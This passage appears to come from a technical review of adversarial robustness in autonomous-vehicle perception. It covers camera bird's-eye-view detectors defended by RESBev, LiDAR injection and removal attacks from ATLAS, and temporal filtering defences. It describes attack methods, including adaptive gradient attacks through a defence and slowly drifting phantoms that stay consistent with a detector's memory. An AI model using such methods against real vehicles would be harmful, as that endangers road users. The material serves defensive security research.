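| Snow (not in training) | 0.302 | 0.437 | 0.509 |
| Crashed cameras (not in training) | 0.298 | 0.449 | 0.512 |

RESBev almost restores the clean score, even under corruptions absent from its training data. It lowers BEVFormer's speed from 2.7 to 2.4 frames per second and raises its memory use from 8.4 to 9.8 gigabytes.

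### One perturbed frame or many?

How much these scores mean depends on whether the frame before the corrupted one was clean, which Zhuo and colleagues do not specify for their main tests. The results for crashed cameras suggest that it was. At the highest severity, four of the six cameras were blank, yet Lift, Splat, Shoot with RESBev kept an IoU of 28.3%, compared with 33.3% on clean images. The two working cameras could not see most of the street, so much of the repaired grid must have come from the earlier frame. If that frame had also lost four cameras at random, any given view would have had only a 56% chance of appearing in at least one of the two frames.

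The PGD results fit this reading. As the attack got stronger, the IoU of BEVFormer alone fell from 26.1% to 11.4%, but with RESBev it stayed at 38.9%. The predictor alone, which ignores the current images, accounts for 35.5 of the 38.8 points RESBev averaged over the training corruptions. The main scores therefore probably measure performance on a single bad frame that follows a good one, when even a half-second-old picture of the street is very useful.

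In a separate test, Zhuo and colleagues corrupted every frame for 50 steps and fed each repaired grid into the next prediction. Under PGD, the IoU was 31.5% after one step, 30.9% after ten and 30.8% after 50. Under C&W, it fell from 30.8% to 30.1%. Nearly all of the decline came in the first ten steps. They describe this as "limited error accumulation", and the scores support that for the attacks they used.

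The test covered only Lift, Splat, Shoot, which has no memory. BEVFormer with RESBev has two memories, and it is unclear whether BEVFormer's own memory stores repaired or corrupted features. The test's time span is also uncertain. No nuScenes scene has 50 keyframes, so a 50-frame run within one scene would have to include unlabelled images. At the full camera rate, it would last about four seconds.

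### An attacker who knows about the defence

Zhuo and colleagues report no attack designed to defeat RESBev, and one of their results suggests that their PGD attack did not account for it. When they raised the attack's budget from 1 to 2 to 4 brightness levels, with more steps each time, the IoU of SimpleBEV with RESBev rose from 30.8% to 31.7% to 32.4%. An attack computed through RESBev should not weaken as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. An attack computed against SimpleBEV alone could weaken, because it was made for a different network.

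Research on image classifiers shows why this matters. Several defences purify an image, or its features, before classifying it. *Keep It Real* (2025) warns that defences often overstate their robustness when they have not been tested with strong, tailored attacks. *CLIPure* (2025), which purifies features, reports that the attack in its own evaluation did not receive the full gradient through the purification steps, which hid the defence's vulnerability. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) makes exact gradients practical to compute for defences that repeat many random steps, and notes that such defences are particularly vulnerable once the attacker has those gradients.

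RESBev would be easier to attack this way than most of them, because it makes a single pass without random sampling and every part of it is differentiable. The attacker could backpropagate through the predictor and the gate over several frames, as *AdvMTO* does through BEVFormer's memory.

Such an attack might work by staying close to the prediction. Suppose the reconstructor accepts a shift of 0.2 metres between frames as ordinary motion. An attacker who shifts a parked car's apparent position by that much in each frame has displaced it by two metres after ten frames, while each grid is consistent with the one before it.

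### ATLAS: added and removed points

*ATLAS* uses driving sequences from the Waymo dataset to simulate an attacker who can aim laser pulses at the LiDAR to add false points and suppress real ones. The injection attack replays recorded returns from a real vehicle to make a phantom vehicle appear ahead of the car. It succeeds if the detector outputs a box that closely matches the phantom. The removal attack deletes most of the points in a sector around a real vehicle and succeeds if no box closely matches that vehicle.

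The table gives success rates for two attacks, inserting a phantom of 500 to 1,000 points at a fixed place in the world and removing 90% of the points in a 60-degree sector.

| Detector | Frames | Clean mAP | Injection succeeds | Removal succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 53% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
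| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

CenterPoint and CenterPoint-4f are the closest pair to compare because they differ mainly in the number of frames. With three extra frames, removal attacks succeeded less often and injection attacks more often. Going from four to eight frames in MSF again made injection attacks succeed more often, and it did not reduce the success of removal attacks.

*ATLAS* considers two explanations for the injection results. The first is that memory passes on false geometry. Multi-frame detectors usually use their memory only after proposing boxes, so they merge the current scan into the stored state with little checking. Once a phantom is in that state, later predictions can inherit it. Consistent with this, injection succeeded most often at the end of an attack, then became less successful as clean frames replaced the attacked ones. But a phantom at a fixed place also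 gets closer as the car drives towards it, which could account for some of the rise in success during the attack.

The second explanation is the training data. Many LiDAR detectors learn from scans into which developers have pasted objects from other scenes, a technique called ground-truth sampling. Pasted objects, like phantoms, often leave points in the scan that should be hidden behind something else. A detector trained on them may have learned to accept object-like clusters that don't fit the rest of the scan.

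The cause may also be simpler, since a detector that outputs boxes more readily will find more of both the weakened real cars and the phantoms. DSVT, which uses no past frames and has higher clean accuracy than CenterPoint, shows the same shift (37% for injection and 71% for removal).

### Latent occupancy tracking

To separate the two explanations, the *ATLAS* researchers built latent occupancy tracking (LOT), a module that checks the scan before the detector proposes any boxes. They added it to PHiM, which processes a LiDAR scan in sectors as the sensor rotates. LOT estimates how likely each part of a sector is to be occupied, forecasts the same map from earlier sectors, and averages the two:

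$$X^{\text{final}} = 0.5\,X^{\text{current}} + 0.5\,X^{\text{forecast}}.$$

It then discards the parts of the scan with low confidence and passes the rest to the detector.

The "earlier" sectors belong to the same scan, so LOT stores what the sensor measured in a neighbouring direction a fraction of a rotation ago, not data from previous frames. The experiment therefore tests memory over time only in a very limited sense, and it cannot show what happens when an attacker has perturbed a memory of past frames.

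| Attack | PHiM | PHiM with LOT |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, 20-degree sector (all points) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Removal, 50-degree sector (90% of points) | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| Removal, 60-degree sector (90% of points) | 86.8% | 82.3% |
| Injection, fixed in the world, 100–200 points | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Injection, fixed in the world, 300–500 points | 24.4% | 30.2% |
| Injection, fixed in the world, 500–1,000 points | 31.7% | 32.3% |

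LOT helped against removal mainly where a tenth of the points survived. One would expect this from a filter, because the forecast can make it keep a few weak points but cannot bring back points that are gone. On average, attack success fell by about two percentage points over the six removal settings and rose by about 2.4 points over the six injection settings, although it fell slightly for the largest phantom that moved with the car.

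*ATLAS* argues that errors accumulating over time are unlikely to explain the increase, since LOT works within one frame, and that the result supports the training explanation. The first claim is reasonable, but the second needs a direct test, such as training PHiM with and without pasted objects, which the paper does not report. LOT also raised PHiM's clean mAP from 49.0 to 54.3 (both versions were trained on a twentieth of the training data), so a general increase in sensitivity could explain the changes under both attacks.

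### Why false evidence is harder to handle

A worked example shows why memory helps more when an attack removes evidence than when it adds evidence. The example uses LOT's equal weights but, unlike LOT, applies them to successive frames. Each region has a score between 0 and 1. The new score is the average of the current evidence and the previous score, and the detector keeps a region that scores at least 0.3. A visible car gives evidence of 0.9.

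| Object | Attacked frame 1 | Attacked frame 2 | Attacked frame 3 | Clean frame 1 | Clean frame 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known car, points removed | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Phantom car | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Real car that has just appeared | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

In the first attacked frame, the hidden car and the phantom have the same score, because the hidden car appears only in the history and the phantom only in the current scan. A cut-off low enough to keep the hidden car also accepts the phantom. A higher one would reject the phantom for a frame, but it would also lose the hidden car and delay the detection of every real car that comes into view.

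From the second frame on, the attack has also changed the history. The hidden car drops below the cut-off as the memory of it fades. The phantom's score rises because the memory now supports it, and the detector still keeps it in the first clean frame after the attack. Memory can fill in missing evidence as long as it retains something from before the attack. Distinguishing a phantom from a real car that has just turned into the street requires evidence from elsewhere, such as another sensor.

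RESBev has the same difficulty. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that its prediction cannot include a car that suddenly drives into the scene, so the reconstructor has to accept some features that the prediction lacks. They do not report separate scores for objects that have just appeared or for false objects that an attacker has added.

### What each design choice costs

A shorter window limits how long an attacked frame can have any influence. *Exploring Recurrent Long-term Temporal Fusion for Multi-view 3D Perception* gives the cost for a camera detector on clean nuScenes keyframes, with a separate training run for each row:

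| Past frames | mAP | NDS | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.323 | 0.382 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.450 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.359 | 0.471 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.375 | 0.483 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 0.379 | 0.489 | 0.34 |
| All | 0.379 | 0.492 | 0.33 |

A single past frame provides about 60% of the gain in NDS, and a limit of eight frames lowers NDS by only 0.009. A fixed window can also be as accurate as recurrent fusion. Koh and colleagues measured an NDS of 0.507 with a fixed window of 16 past frames and 0.504 with plain recurrent fusion, before they added their own improvements.

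A detector that also has LiDAR loses still less accuracy when it uses fewer past frames. In *MV2DFusion* (2024), six past frames added 0.016 to NDS and six more added 0.002. Longer windows can even reduce accuracy. In *Towards Temporal Fusion Beyond the Field of View* (2025), which reconstructs whole scenes from camera images, accuracy peaked at four frames and then declined.

The detector in *Exploring Object-Centric Temporal Modeling for Efficient Multi-View 3D Object Detection* (2023) keeps its history in a first-in, first-out queue whose length users can change after training. But the detector updates its stored objects recursively, so newer entries may contain information from dropped entries. A short queue may therefore not guarantee recovery as a fixed window of separately computed grids does.

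A defender can also clear a recurrent memory at regular intervals. If the NDS scores above, with interpolation between them, apply to a detector that has just been reset, resetting every eight keyframes would lower the average NDS by about 0.034. That is almost four times the drop from using an eight-frame window, which also limits the history to about four seconds. Most of the loss would occur just after each reset, when the velocity error would be close to 0.94 metres per second.

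*RayMap3R* (2026), a method for reconstructing scenes from video, notes that when similar models reset, they restart from a repeated frame and then produce geometry that doesn't line up with their earlier geometry. If that frame was attacked, it also carries the attack past the reset.

The weight of the stored state is harder to choose. In the simple recurrent fusion of *Exploring Recurrent Long-term Temporal Fusion for Multi-view 3D Perception*, the fused grid *H* at frame *i* is a sum over the single-frame grids *B*:

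$$H_i=\sum_{j\le i} B_j * V_{\text{cur}} * V_{\text{mem}}^{\,i-j},$$

leaving out the alignment. *V*<sub>cur</sub> and *V*<sub>mem</sub> are learned filters, and a past frame goes through the memory filter once for every update since. Scaling that filter by 0.8 would leave the previous frame with 80% of its influence and one from five updates ago with 33%. The detector would recover sooner after an attack, but it would also depend more on the current images during one. None of these studies measures clean accuracy at different weights. RESBev learns its gate from data and loses no clean accuracy, but an attacker who can influence the current images can also influence the gate.

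A detector can compare the current frame with past frames, rather than blending them, and raise an alarm when they disagree. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) does this for phantom objects that appear five to eight metres ahead, and assumes the attacker knows how the check works. *ADoPT* (2023) compares the points themselves. It focuses on phantoms injected into a single frame and leaves removal attacks to future work.

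For longer attacks, *ADoPT* proposes deleting the false points as soon as it detects them, so that the next scan is compared with a clean one. This protects the history as long as the check catches the phantom when it first appears; otherwise, the phantom becomes part of the reference for the next comparison. A stricter check would miss fewer phantoms but raise more false alarms over real cars and pedestrians as they come into view.
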